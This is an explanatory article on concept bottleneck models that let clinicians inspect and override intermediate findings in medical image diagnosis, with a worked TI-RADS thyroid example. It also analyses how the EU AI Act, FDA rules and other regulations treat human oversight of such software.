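# Concept-based models that clinicians can inspect and override in medical image diagnosis

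## How a concept-based diagnostic model works and what a clinician can change

A concept-based diagnostic model is a machine-learning system that analyses a medical image in two steps. It first estimates findings that a clinician would recognise by name, such as an irregular margin on a breast mass or a narrowed joint space in a knee. It then derives a diagnosis or a severity score from those findings. Most deep-learning systems for medical images map pixels straight to a diagnosis, so a doctor who disagrees with the result has no intermediate findings to check or correct.

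Researchers call the named findings concepts. Computer-vision groups built models of this kind around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) returned to the idea with modern networks and gave the design its present name. In the paper's main example, a radiologist grades arthritis from a knee X-ray with a model's help. If she realises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she changes that one value and the model recomputes the grade.

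### The two parts of the model

A concept bottleneck model consists of a concept predictor, g, and a diagnosis head, f. The concept predictor takes an image x and produces a list of numbers ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. The diagnosis head takes that list and produces the diagnosis ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). The hats mark predictions; c and y without hats are the labels that human readers or another source assigned to the image.

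The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only the concept values, not the image. Two patients whose images yield the same concept values therefore get the same diagnosis, even if the images differ in other ways. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, g is a standard image network that outputs ten graded values for joint space narrowing, bone spurs, calcification and similar findings, and f is a small three-layer network that converts those values into a severity grade.

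The knee findings are grades, while concepts in skin imaging are more often yes-or-no findings, for which g outputs a probability. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls a model "soft" if its head receives these probabilities and "hard" if its head receives only the yes or no. In a soft model, a clinician rules out a finding with a predicted probability of 0.7 by changing that value to 0.

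### Training, and why it matters for later corrections

Developers need training images that carry both a diagnosis label y and concept labels c. Write Lc for a loss that measures how far the predicted concept values lie from their labels, and Ly for the corresponding loss on the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to fit the two parts, with every loss summed over the training images:

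- Independent training chooses g to minimise Lc(g(x), c) and, separately, chooses f to minimise Ly(f(c), y). The head learns from labelled concept values and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then chooses f to minimise Ly(f(g(x)), y). The head learns from the predictor's outputs, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Lc(g(x), c), where λ is a positive number that the developer sets.

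In joint training, the weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to diagnostic accuracy. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

How the head is trained affects anyone who later wants to correct the model. A clinician's correction resembles a label more than a prediction, and an independently trained head has learned from labels. Sequential and joint heads have learned from the predictor's outputs, which are distributed differently, so a corrected value may be an unusual input for them. Joint training with a small λ also risks what researchers call leakage, where g can drift towards whatever helps the diagnosis until the number labelled "bone spur" carries information that has little to do with bone spurs.

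In sequential and joint models, the head often receives a yes-or-no concept as the raw score from which the software computes a probability, and no fixed score means "present" or "absent". Koh and colleagues therefore insert the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training when the finding is present and the 5th percentile when it is absent. When a clinician ticks a box in such a system, the software enters a number that the developer has set in advance. This method does not always work. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports experiments on bird and animal photographs with an incomplete list of concepts, in which jointly trained models that pass raw scores to the head became less accurate as the researchers corrected more values. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so mistaken corrections do not explain the decline.

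### Where the concept labels come from

Someone or something has to label the concepts in thousands of images. Expert annotation is the most direct source of labels and the most expensive. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate, and they consider this the main barrier to practical adoption. Of the 123 papers since 2020 that they counted, 72 used a set of bird photographs. Fifteen used SkinCon, the most popular medical dataset, which has 3,230 skin images and 48 concepts, and six used the knee X-rays.

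Expert labels can also be unreliable. Most of the concept grades in the knee data come from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. Skirzyński and colleagues describe the concepts in SkinCon, the dermoscopy set Derm7pt and the chest X-ray set CheXpert as subjective.

Developers can get concept labels more cheaply from written reports. CheXpert has 224,316 images labeled for 14 findings, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. Radiologists leave out much of what they saw or ruled out, so for many images a finding is "not mentioned", and the developer must decide whether to treat it as absent.

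The newest source is another AI model. In the method of *Concepts from Representations* (2026), multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, name the concepts and score them. In *Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues tried something similar with skin images, replacing dermatologists' concept labels in the training data with labels from a dermatology foundation model (a large network pretrained on general skin data). On the original test set, diagnostic performance barely changed. The AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, went from 0.812 to 0.809 for their model and from 0.725 to 0.726 for a plain concept bottleneck model.

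Diagnostic accuracy can stay the same when the source of the concept labels changes completely, so it may be a poor test of those labels. A clinician who intends to read and correct the concepts needs to know how accurate the concepts themselves are.

### What an override does

Suppose the model has m concepts and a clinician decides that concept k should have the value cₖ′ and not the predicted ĉₖ. A concept override puts the new value in the old one's place, leaves every other value alone and recomputes the diagnosis:

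ŷ′ = f(ĉ₁, …, cₖ′, …, ĉₘ)

Papers usually call this an intervention. Under the formula, the other concept values don't change, even if they are clinically tied to the finding the clinician corrected. A clinician who corrects one of two linked findings has to correct the other by hand, unless the designers have built in a way to pass the change along.

Replacing a concept value also doesn't show cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling value can improve the model's grade, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the joint.

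In most published experiments, no clinician supplies the new value. Koh and colleagues tested knee X-rays using oracle corrections, in which a program, rather than a radiologist, looks up the dataset's own label and inserts it. The error fell with these corrections.

Researchers also use "intervention" for operations other than overriding a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish correcting a predicted value from editing the image, for instance by digitally enhancing faint dots on a lesion until the concept predictor detects them. Zhao and colleagues' model computes an importance weight for each concept and bases the diagnosis on those weights. The researchers made the test-time corrections themselves by adjusting the weights. Lowering a concept's weight is at best an indirect way for a dermatologist to state that a finding is absent from the skin.

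### A worked example with a published table

Radiology had standard lists of findings long before concept bottleneck models. A descriptor lexicon defines terms for imaging findings, and a professional body publishes it so that different readers use those terms in the same way. The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains BI-RADS for the breast and TI-RADS for the thyroid. According to ACR's *Thyroid Imaging Reporting & Data System (TI-RADS)* page, its committees set out to write a lexicon for all thyroid nodules on ultrasound and then build a risk system on it, so that practitioners know which nodules warrant a biopsy. A concept-based model also separates findings from diagnosis, but its concept predictor identifies the findings instead of a human, and its diagnosis head then uses them.

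TI-RADS scores five features of a nodule: composition, echogenicity (how bright the tissue appears on ultrasound), shape, margin and echogenic foci (bright spots). The clinician picks one option for each of the first four features and every option that applies for bright spots, then adds up the points. *Thyroid Nodule Characterization* gives this rule and the full point table.

Suppose a model predicts that a 1.2 cm nodule is solid, hypoechoic (darker than the surrounding gland) and taller than it is wide, with a smooth margin and no bright spots. A clinician looking at the same image sees that the nodule is wider than it is tall.

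| Feature | Predicted value | Points | After the override | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | solid | 2 | solid | 2 |
| Echogenicity | hypoechoic | 2 | hypoechoic | 2 |
| Shape | taller than wide | 3 | wider than tall | 0 |
| Margin | smooth | 0 | smooth | 0 |
| Echogenic foci | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Total and level | TR5, highly suspicious | 7 | TR4, moderately suspicious | 4 |
| Advice at 1.2 cm | biopsy | | follow-up ultrasound | |

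The thresholds come from ACR's *Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System Lexicon Directory*. Nodules with 7 or more points are level TR5 and call for a fine-needle biopsy from 1 cm. Nodules with 4 to 6 points are level TR4 and call for follow-up from 1 cm and a biopsy from 1.5 cm. *The 2017 ACR TI-RADS* (Pires, Mustafá and Magalhães, 2022) shows ultrasound images of both kinds of nodule and arrives at the same totals. *Clinical diagnostic value of American College of Radiology thyroid imaging report* gives an aggregate malignancy risk of 5.9 to 12.8 per cent for TR4 and 20.8 to 68.4 per cent for TR5.

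The effect of a correction depends on which concept is changed and on the nodule's size and current score. If the same nodule measured 2 cm, the shape override would still lower the level from TR5 to TR4, but the advice would be a biopsy either way. Changing "hypoechoic" to "very hypoechoic" would raise the score from 7 to 8 without changing the level or the advice. Changing the composition can have a much larger effect. Pires and colleagues note that a spongiform nodule, one made up mostly of tiny cysts, scores zero whatever its other features, so changing "solid" to "spongiform" would move this nodule from the highest level to the lowest. The number of corrected concepts is therefore a poor measure of how much the corrections achieved.

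The exact wording of a concept matters too. In TI-RADS, an irregular margin scores 2 points and an ill-defined margin scores none, because studies have not linked ill-defined margins to cancer. A model with a single concept called "unclear margin" would merge the two, and a clinician could not separate them by overriding it.

The head in this example is a published table. A doctor can check its arithmetic by hand, and a committee has published a defence of its weights. It also has rules for missing values. Under ACR's alternative chart, readers treat a nodule as solid if they cannot determine its composition, and as isoechoic (as bright as the gland) if they cannot determine its echogenicity. Most research models learn their heads from data, and a learned head may respond to a finding in a way that no clinician would endorse. In one correction that Zhao and colleagues present as a success,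 raising the weight of "atypical pigment network" in a skin image changes the diagnosis from melanoma to harmless naevus. Dermatologists count an atypical pigment network as a sign of melanoma, so if the weight reflects the presence of the finding, the head reached the right diagnosis by treating a sign of melanoma as evidence against it.

Lexicons also change over time and differ between regions. According to the ACR (2025) summary, the new BI-RADS manual removes "microlobulated" as a margin type, classifies such margins as indistinct, and brings back "lobulated" as a shape. A model trained on the 2013 edition would still predict microlobulated margins. *Variability of ChatGPT in Interpreting the Lexicon of ACR-TIRADS, EU-TIRADS, and K-TIRADS* notes discrepancies between the terms of the American, European and Korean thyroid systems. Doctors at a hospital that follows the European system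 could find that using an American-trained model means correcting findings they do not normally report.

### Reading, changing, rejecting and rewriting

A clinician can do four different things with a concept-based diagnostic model, and studies and product descriptions do not always distinguish between them.

A clinician can read a concept without changing anything in the system. If the screen shows "taller than wide", she can compare that with the ultrasound image and trust the result more or less depending on whether they match. Some models allow only this kind of reading. Koh and colleagues describe networks that predict the concepts and the diagnosis side by side from the same image. The concepts may be accurate and useful, but the diagnosis does not depend on them, so editing one would not change it.

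She can override a concept. The model then recomputes the points and the TR category, so the record stays consistent, with the nodule listed as wider than tall, 4 points and TR4.

A clinician can reject the diagnosis itself. This is an output override, and it works with any system, including one that offers no explanation. If she only changes TR5 to TR4, the stored findings still add up to 7 points, and the record doesn't show why she disagreed. Output override is still the only honest option when she accepts every finding on the list but rejects the conclusion because of something that isn't on it, such as the patient's history or last year's scan. To express that disagreement through a concept override, she would have to enter a finding she knows to be false.

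Finally, she can edit the report text, for example by rewriting a sentence the software drafted about a nodule being taller than wide. People who read the report then get the right information. But unless the software links the sentence to the underlying value, the model's score remains 7, and any other program that uses it receives the uncorrected score.

All four differ from what a saliency map offers. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the image, in which bright colours mark the regions that most affected the output. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) classes such maps among the techniques that developers apply after the fact to networks whose reasoning is not transparent, and describes them as approximations of which regions influenced a prediction. A heatmap that is bright along the edge of the thyroid nodule shows a location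 but not the finding, which could be a tall shape (3 points), a lobulated margin (2 points) or an ill-defined margin (none). It also contains no value that a clinician could correct, so a doctor who thinks it highlights the wrong place can only distrust the diagnosis or reject it.

### Variants of the design

The plain bottleneck needs concept labels for every training image, and its list of concepts limits how good its diagnosis can be. Researchers have relaxed these constraints in several ways, each of which changes what an override can do.

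Post-hoc bottlenecks start from a network already trained to classify images. The developer leaves the network unchanged and builds a concept bank, a set of directions in the network's internal representation that correspond to named findings. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the usual ways to find these directions. One is to collect images with and without a finding, average the network's internal features over each group, and use the difference between the averages as the direction. Another is to train a simple linear classifier for the finding and use its weights. The model then scores a new image along each direction, and a new head, usually linear, turns the scores into a diagnosis. Only the images used to define the directions need concept labels, so the method requires much less labeling. A clinician can still override a finding for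 one patient by replacing its score, but if the head receives raw scores, somebody must again decide what number stands for "present".

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) shows that users can also edit the model itself by changing the weight that the head gives to a concept. This affects all later patients, whereas changing a concept value affects only one. The edit needs no new data and could remove a known false association. It is closer to maintenance than to diagnosis, and a hospital would presumably not want individual doctors to do it while seeing patients.

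*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced concept embeddings, which replace the single number for each concept with a vector, a short list of numbers. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" (v⁺) and one for "absent" (v⁻), and a probability p that the finding is there. The head receives the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. An override sets p to 1 or 0, so the head receives only v⁺ or only v⁻. The clinician can therefore decide whether the finding is present but can't change the contents of the vector, which the network computed from the image and which may hold much more information than a yes or a no.

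Developers prepare these models for corrections by randomly inserting true concept values during training. *Concept Embedding Models* reports that inserting them more often slightly lowers accuracy when no corrections are made but raises it when they are. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) adds a component that suggests which concept to correct next, given the ones already corrected. A busy clinician might value that more than the extra accuracy, because she will rarely check 48 findings on one lesion. In both papers, the corrections used in training are simulated and don't include the mistakes and hesitations of people in a real clinic.

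Models with a side path let image information reach the diagnosis without passing through the named concepts. Developers add this path because any list of findings is incomplete, and a model confined to the list cannot use information the list omits. In the simplest version, the developer adds a correction term r to the output of the head, so the score becomes f(g(x)) + r(x).

Koh and colleagues already recognized that the side path may use the same finding that the clinician is correcting. Suppose a thyroid model with a side path has counted the tall shape twice, once as a named concept and once inside r(x). The doctor's override removes only the first count, and the second stays in the score where she cannot see it. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls the property at risk intervenability, meaning that accuracy keeps rising as more concept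 values match the truth.

How much harm this does in practice seems to depend on how the model is built. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a linear side path to post-hoc bottlenecks and tested them on data that included two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, using simulated corrections and no clinicians. Average performance improved slightly, and the benefit from each further correction stayed about the same. This is roughly what one would expect when the developer trains the side path last and adds its output, r(x), to the score. With a linear head, an override shifts the score by the concept's weight times the size of the change, with or without r(x). But the side path changes the starting score, so a correction that would have changed the diagnosis in a plain bottleneck may no longer be enough to change it.

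Hybrid models, in which the developer trains the side path together with the rest of the model, give no such assurance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) builds them by adding unlabelled units next to the concept units. Its black-box baseline uses the same architecture, with 500 extra units and a concept loss weighted at zero. A user could change the value of any concept unit in that baseline and might well see the diagnosis change, even though the unit doesn't stand for any finding because the concept loss played no part in training.

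## What medical device and AI law requires

European law will require manufacturers of high-risk diagnostic software to let clinicians disregard or reverse its results. Neither that law nor the American rules for imaging software require manufacturers to let clinicians override the concepts a model uses to reach a result.

A duty to let clinicians reject a result arguably leads to a duty to let them see what produced it, because otherwise they have little basis for rejecting it. To assess this argument, it helps to check whether each provision requires information about the software, control over its final result, or access to its intermediate findings.

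### Transparency, oversight and explanation in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Most fall on the provider, normally the manufacturer, and some on the deployer, which for imaging software is the hospital or clinic that uses it. A system can be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive applications such as biometric identification. Software is also high-risk if it is a product regulated under a safety law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

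*Annex I* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) at point 11 of Section A. The MDR requires an outside assessment for most diagnostic software, so a thyroid or mammography model sold in Europe will usually be high-risk under Annex I.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires manufacturers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous and the measures for human oversight. Two items come close to requiring an explanation, though both apply only "where applicable". The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and give deployers information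 that helps them interpret that output.

Because of that qualifier, the manufacturer of a thyroid classifier that returns only a malignancy score, such as 0.82, has nothing to describe under the first item if the software has no explanation function. The manufacturer must still explain what the score means and how often the software is right. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that help with Article 13. It refers to these techniques in general, so either a saliency map or a list of concepts could serve.

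Article 14 adds power over the result. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people whom the hospital assigns to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own correct judgement
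- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The power to override applies to "the output", and the article does not mention intermediate values. A manufacturer may build oversight measures into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. A rule that a radiologist reads every scan herself could therefore be part of the oversight, even though it requires no software feature.

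The AI Act requires manufacturers to enable users to stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that users resist it. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording even if a radiologist with a long queue of scans keeps accepting the software's answers without checking them.

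Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies to decisions based on systems "listed in Annex III", which excludes imaging software that is high-risk only through Annex I. Some products could come under both annexes, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage.

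Even then, the right belongs to the affected person, usually the patient, not to the clinician using the software. That person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could answer that the software flagged a probable bleed, a radiologist checked the scan and agreed, and the patient went to surgery as a result. It would not have to produce a table of concept values.

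Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points to Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which concern decisions based solely on automated processing. A diagnosis that a doctor makes will not normally count as such a decision, but this is less certain when the doctor only signs what the software produces. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as itself a decision where a lender draws strongly on it. Applying that reasoning to a diagnostic score would extend the judgment, and the patient would again be the person entitled to the explanation.

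### When the European duties begin, and whether they will survive

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind manufacturers of imaging software. The original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applied them from 2 August 2027 to systems that are high-risk through Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A manufacturer whose product falls under both annexes would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

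The European Parliament and Council exempted systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their designs change significantly. If one unit is sold before the duties begin, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that sold a single copy of a black-box thyroid classifier in 2026 could therefore keep selling it after August 2028 without meeting Article 14. Rebuilding the classifier around a concept bottleneck would probably be a significant enough change to end the exemption, which gives manufacturers a reason not to redesign older black-box products.

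Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline may cover systems intended for public hospitals, but the clause doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to reduce these duties. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it may then limit the matching requirements in the AI Act. It can limit both Article 13 and Article 14, provided that the overall level of protection does not drop. Article 13 seems more likely to be limited, since the MDR already regulates instructions for use in detail.

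The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, would go much further, revising the MDR and amending Annex I of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that it would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of that annex, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Under the Act as now amended, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and a group of closing articles apply to Section B products for most purposes, which excludes Articles 13 and 14.

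Parliamentary committees also tried to move medical devices to Section B through the Omnibus. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper from March, warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. The attempt failed for medical devices, although machinery did move to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported the May agreement with regret because the association, which represents device manufacturers, had wanted a single route to compliance through device law.

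The MDR proposal has reopened the question of whether the AI Act's requirements should apply directly to medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, urged governments to reject the change. It noted that transparency and human oversight would be among the requirements that no longer applied directly, and that nobody knows how far the Commission would restore them through later rules. The association has a stake in the outcome because its members test products, but its description of the legal effect matches the amended Act.

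The gap left by Section B may not be permanent. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws in that section to eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, and for machinery they ordered the Commission to write equivalent rules that apply by August 2028. A similar order for medical devices would preserve much of the content of Article 14 in separate rules. The European Parliament's public health committee appears to favour a similar approach. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that duplicate each other in the AI Act and the MDR, have the Commission propose rules tailored to AI devices, and ensure that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. This is only a negotiating position. Articles 13 and 14 are currently due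 to apply from August 2028, but until the revision is settled, manufacturers can't be certain that those articles will apply to them in their present form.

### The American exemption that imaging software cannot use

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software's reasoning affects whether the software is a medical device at all. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some clinical decision support software from device regulation. Congress added the exclusion through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats it as four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

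1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples such as blood, or patterns and signals recorded by equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

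Exposing every concept may help an imaging model meet the last criterion, but it would not earn the model the exemption. If a screen shows that a nodule scored 7 because it is solid, hypoechoic and taller than wide, the radiologist can check each finding and add up the points. But the software obtained those findings by analysing an ultrasound image, so it fails the first criterion, and software that misses any one criterion is a device, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*.

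The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency did not seek public comment first and that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift. The revision could hardly have made such a shift for imaging, because Congress wrote the image exclusion into the statute and guidance cannot repeal it. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on traditional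 radiology AI because software that analyses images directly is still a device.

The FDA is more lenient with software that starts from a radiologist's findings. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes a new example in which software uses those findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional must review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA places this software under enforcement discretion, which means the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it.

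A calculator that adds up TI-RADS points from a radiologist's findings does the same job as the diagnosis head of a concept bottleneck model, without analysing the image. It may escape active regulation. A concept predictor that fills in the same findings from the ultrasound is a device. If a company joins the two, the combined product analyses images. Letting the radiologist override every predicted value would probably not change its status, because the software still produced the initial values from the image. Hardian Health observe that the guidance is based on what a tool is for, not how it works.

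### What the FDA asks of imaging software instead

If imaging software counts as a device, FDA regulations may impose special controls, which are conditions for a particular type of product. The two most relevant types are defined in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 892.2060 covers software that helps clinicians characterise lesions suspicious for cancer, and section 892.2090 covers software that both detects and characterises findings, such as fractures or lesions.

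Both sections require the manufacturer to describe the algorithm to the FDA, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. The manufacturer must test the software alone and show that it improves the performance of the people reading the images. Manufacturers usually show this with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. The labelling must describe the intended patients, the reading protocol, the recommended training, the compatible imaging equipment and the situations in which the software may fail, and it must summarise the test results.

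These requirements are to provide information and evidence of benefit. Section 892.2060 describes software that characterises lesions from "features or information extracted from the images" and gives the user information about the lesion, which can be a malignancy score. It does not require the software to list the features. The wording could mislead a reader who knows the research on concepts, because in machine learning a feature can be any number that a network computes, including one that no radiologist could name.

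The regulations define these products as aids to the clinician, who controls the result. Section 892.2060 leaves diagnostic and management decisions to the clinical user, and section 892.2090 adds that the software does not replace a clinician's complete review of the case. A radiologist can therefore ignore the software and write her own conclusion. She needs no special button to do this, because the software only informs her decision.

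A company that offers concept override would probably have to include it in this evidence. If the labelling includes an instruction to correct the findings before reading the score, a test in which radiologists only read the score would be weak evidence of how the product performs in use.

The FDA has also endorsed transparency in less binding guiding principles for machine-learning devices, published in June 2024 with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. "When available" has much the same effect as "where applicable" in Article 13. The regulators want manufacturers to tell users how the software reached a result if they can, but do not require them to choose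 a design that makes such an explanation possible.

### The United Kingdom and the American states

Great Britain has no statutory counterpart to Article 14 for diagnostic software. The MHRA regulates such software under general device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. By signing the 2024 principles, it too accepted that a device's logic should be communicated when it is available. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that Britain still prefers guidance, codes of practice and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out new products. The MHRA recently reported on the second phase of its sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock. None of these measures gives clinicians a legal right to see or change concept values.

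American states regulate the professionals and insurers who use AI more than they regulate the software's design. Texas Senate Bill 1188 of 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records created with AI in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use it. A radiologist could meet the review requirement by reading the scan and the software's report. California's Senate Bill 1120 of 2024 requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any health insurer's decision to deny care as not medically necessary, but it does not address how a radiologist reaches a diagnosis.

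State laws of this kind require a person to review the AI's output. That person can inspect how the AI reached it only if the hospital bought a product that allows this.

### Does a right to reject imply a right to see the findings?

Article 14 of the AI Act is the best legal basis for the claim that diagnostic models must show the concepts they use. Its duties don't apply yet, so no court has settled what they mean for imaging software. Joint guidance from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and the MDCG (2025), which represents national device authorities, explains how the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) apply together, but it isn't binding.

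On a narrow reading, an ordinary classifier with a reject button complies. The article lets users override "the output", which includes a malignancy score but not the internal numbers that led to it, unless the manufacturer chooses to display them. The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and manufacturers may leave some of the measures to hospitals. Other parts of the Act support this reading. The words "where applicable" in Article 13 would have no purpose if every high-risk system had to explain its results. Legislators did write an express right to an explanation in Article 86, but they limited it to systems listed in Annex III.

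On a more demanding reading of the article, the manufacturer has to give the radiologist a practical way to tell good results from bad ones. The article requires oversight to be effective, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health. A radiologist who sees only "0.82" can reject the number, but she may have no grounds for doing so when it is wrong. The requirements on anomalies, correct interpretation and automation bias would also add little if a reject button were enough.

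The table compares what the two kinds of product could offer under each part of Article 14.

| The overseer must be able to | An ordinary classifier could offer | A concept-based model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and spot anomalies | Accuracy by patient group, warnings about poor images | A finding that visibly contradicts the image |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen reminders | Findings to check, though users may over-trust those too |
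| Interpret the output correctly | An account of what the score means | The findings behind the score, if their values mean what their names suggest |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A reject button, or a report that the clinician writes | Correction of one finding, with rejection still available |
| Intervene or stop | A way to switch the software off | Concept override, on a broad reading of "intervene" |

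Researchers call a concept override an "intervention", and Article 14, in the last row, speaks of intervening in a system's operation, but the shared word is weak evidence that the law requires concept override. The provision continues with interrupting the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which suggests that the legislators had halting a system in mind. A lawyer could still argue that intervening and interrupting are separate powers, and that changing a value midway through the computation is a way of intervening. But the same clause covers every kind of high-risk system, and most of them have no named concepts to change, so it would be surprising if it required concept override in particular.

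The demanding reading is partly persuasive, because a clinician needs some basis for deciding when to override, and a manufacturer who provides none would have difficulty calling the oversight effective. But concepts are only one possible basis, and the clinician also has the scan itself. The software could mark the suspicious region, show similar cases with known diagnoses, or warn that the image differs from those in its training data. Even if a court decided that she must see the findings, it would need a further argument to require that she can edit them, since reading "taller than wide" next to an image of a wide nodule is enough to make her reject the diagnosis.

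A concept-based design does not guarantee compliance either. A product that let a radiologist edit findings but not reject the final score would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, while an ordinary classifier with a reject button would comply on this point. Displaying the concepts may also create new duties. Once clinicians can read a value labelled "irregular margin", that value is arguably an output, and the manufacturer would then have to help them interpret it correctly. If leakage has added information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to the margin, the label could make correct interpretation harder.

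The law also distinguishes overriding a concept, which uses a function the manufacturer supplied, from changing the weights in the diagnosis head. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, so a hospital that edits the weights could take on the manufacturer's legal responsibility for the product.

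## Arguments for and against requiring concept-level control

None of these laws requires concept override. Ethicists, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether it should be required, and they often have different requirements in mind. Some want software to display its findings, some want clinicians to be able to edit them, and some would ban opaque models wherever a transparent one performs as well. Many of the best-known objections concern after-the-fact explanation, in which a second program tries to explain what a black-box model did. A concept bottleneck works differently, so some of those objections don't apply to it.

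### A clinician can check a finding but not a probability

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, compares a bare AI prediction to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%". The argument behind the comparison is that a diagnostic model should report findings as well as a score, because a clinician should be able to check advice before she acts on it in a serious case. She can compare "irregular margin" with the image, but nothing in the image corresponds to 94%.

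The review also gives a practical reason to want such checks. Some models learned to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Such a model does well on test images but fails on patients who have no drain yet, the ones who need the diagnosis. A radiologist who saw only a low probability of pneumothorax would not know what had gone wrong, but she would if she also saw "edge of collapsed lung: absent" beside an image that showed the edge.

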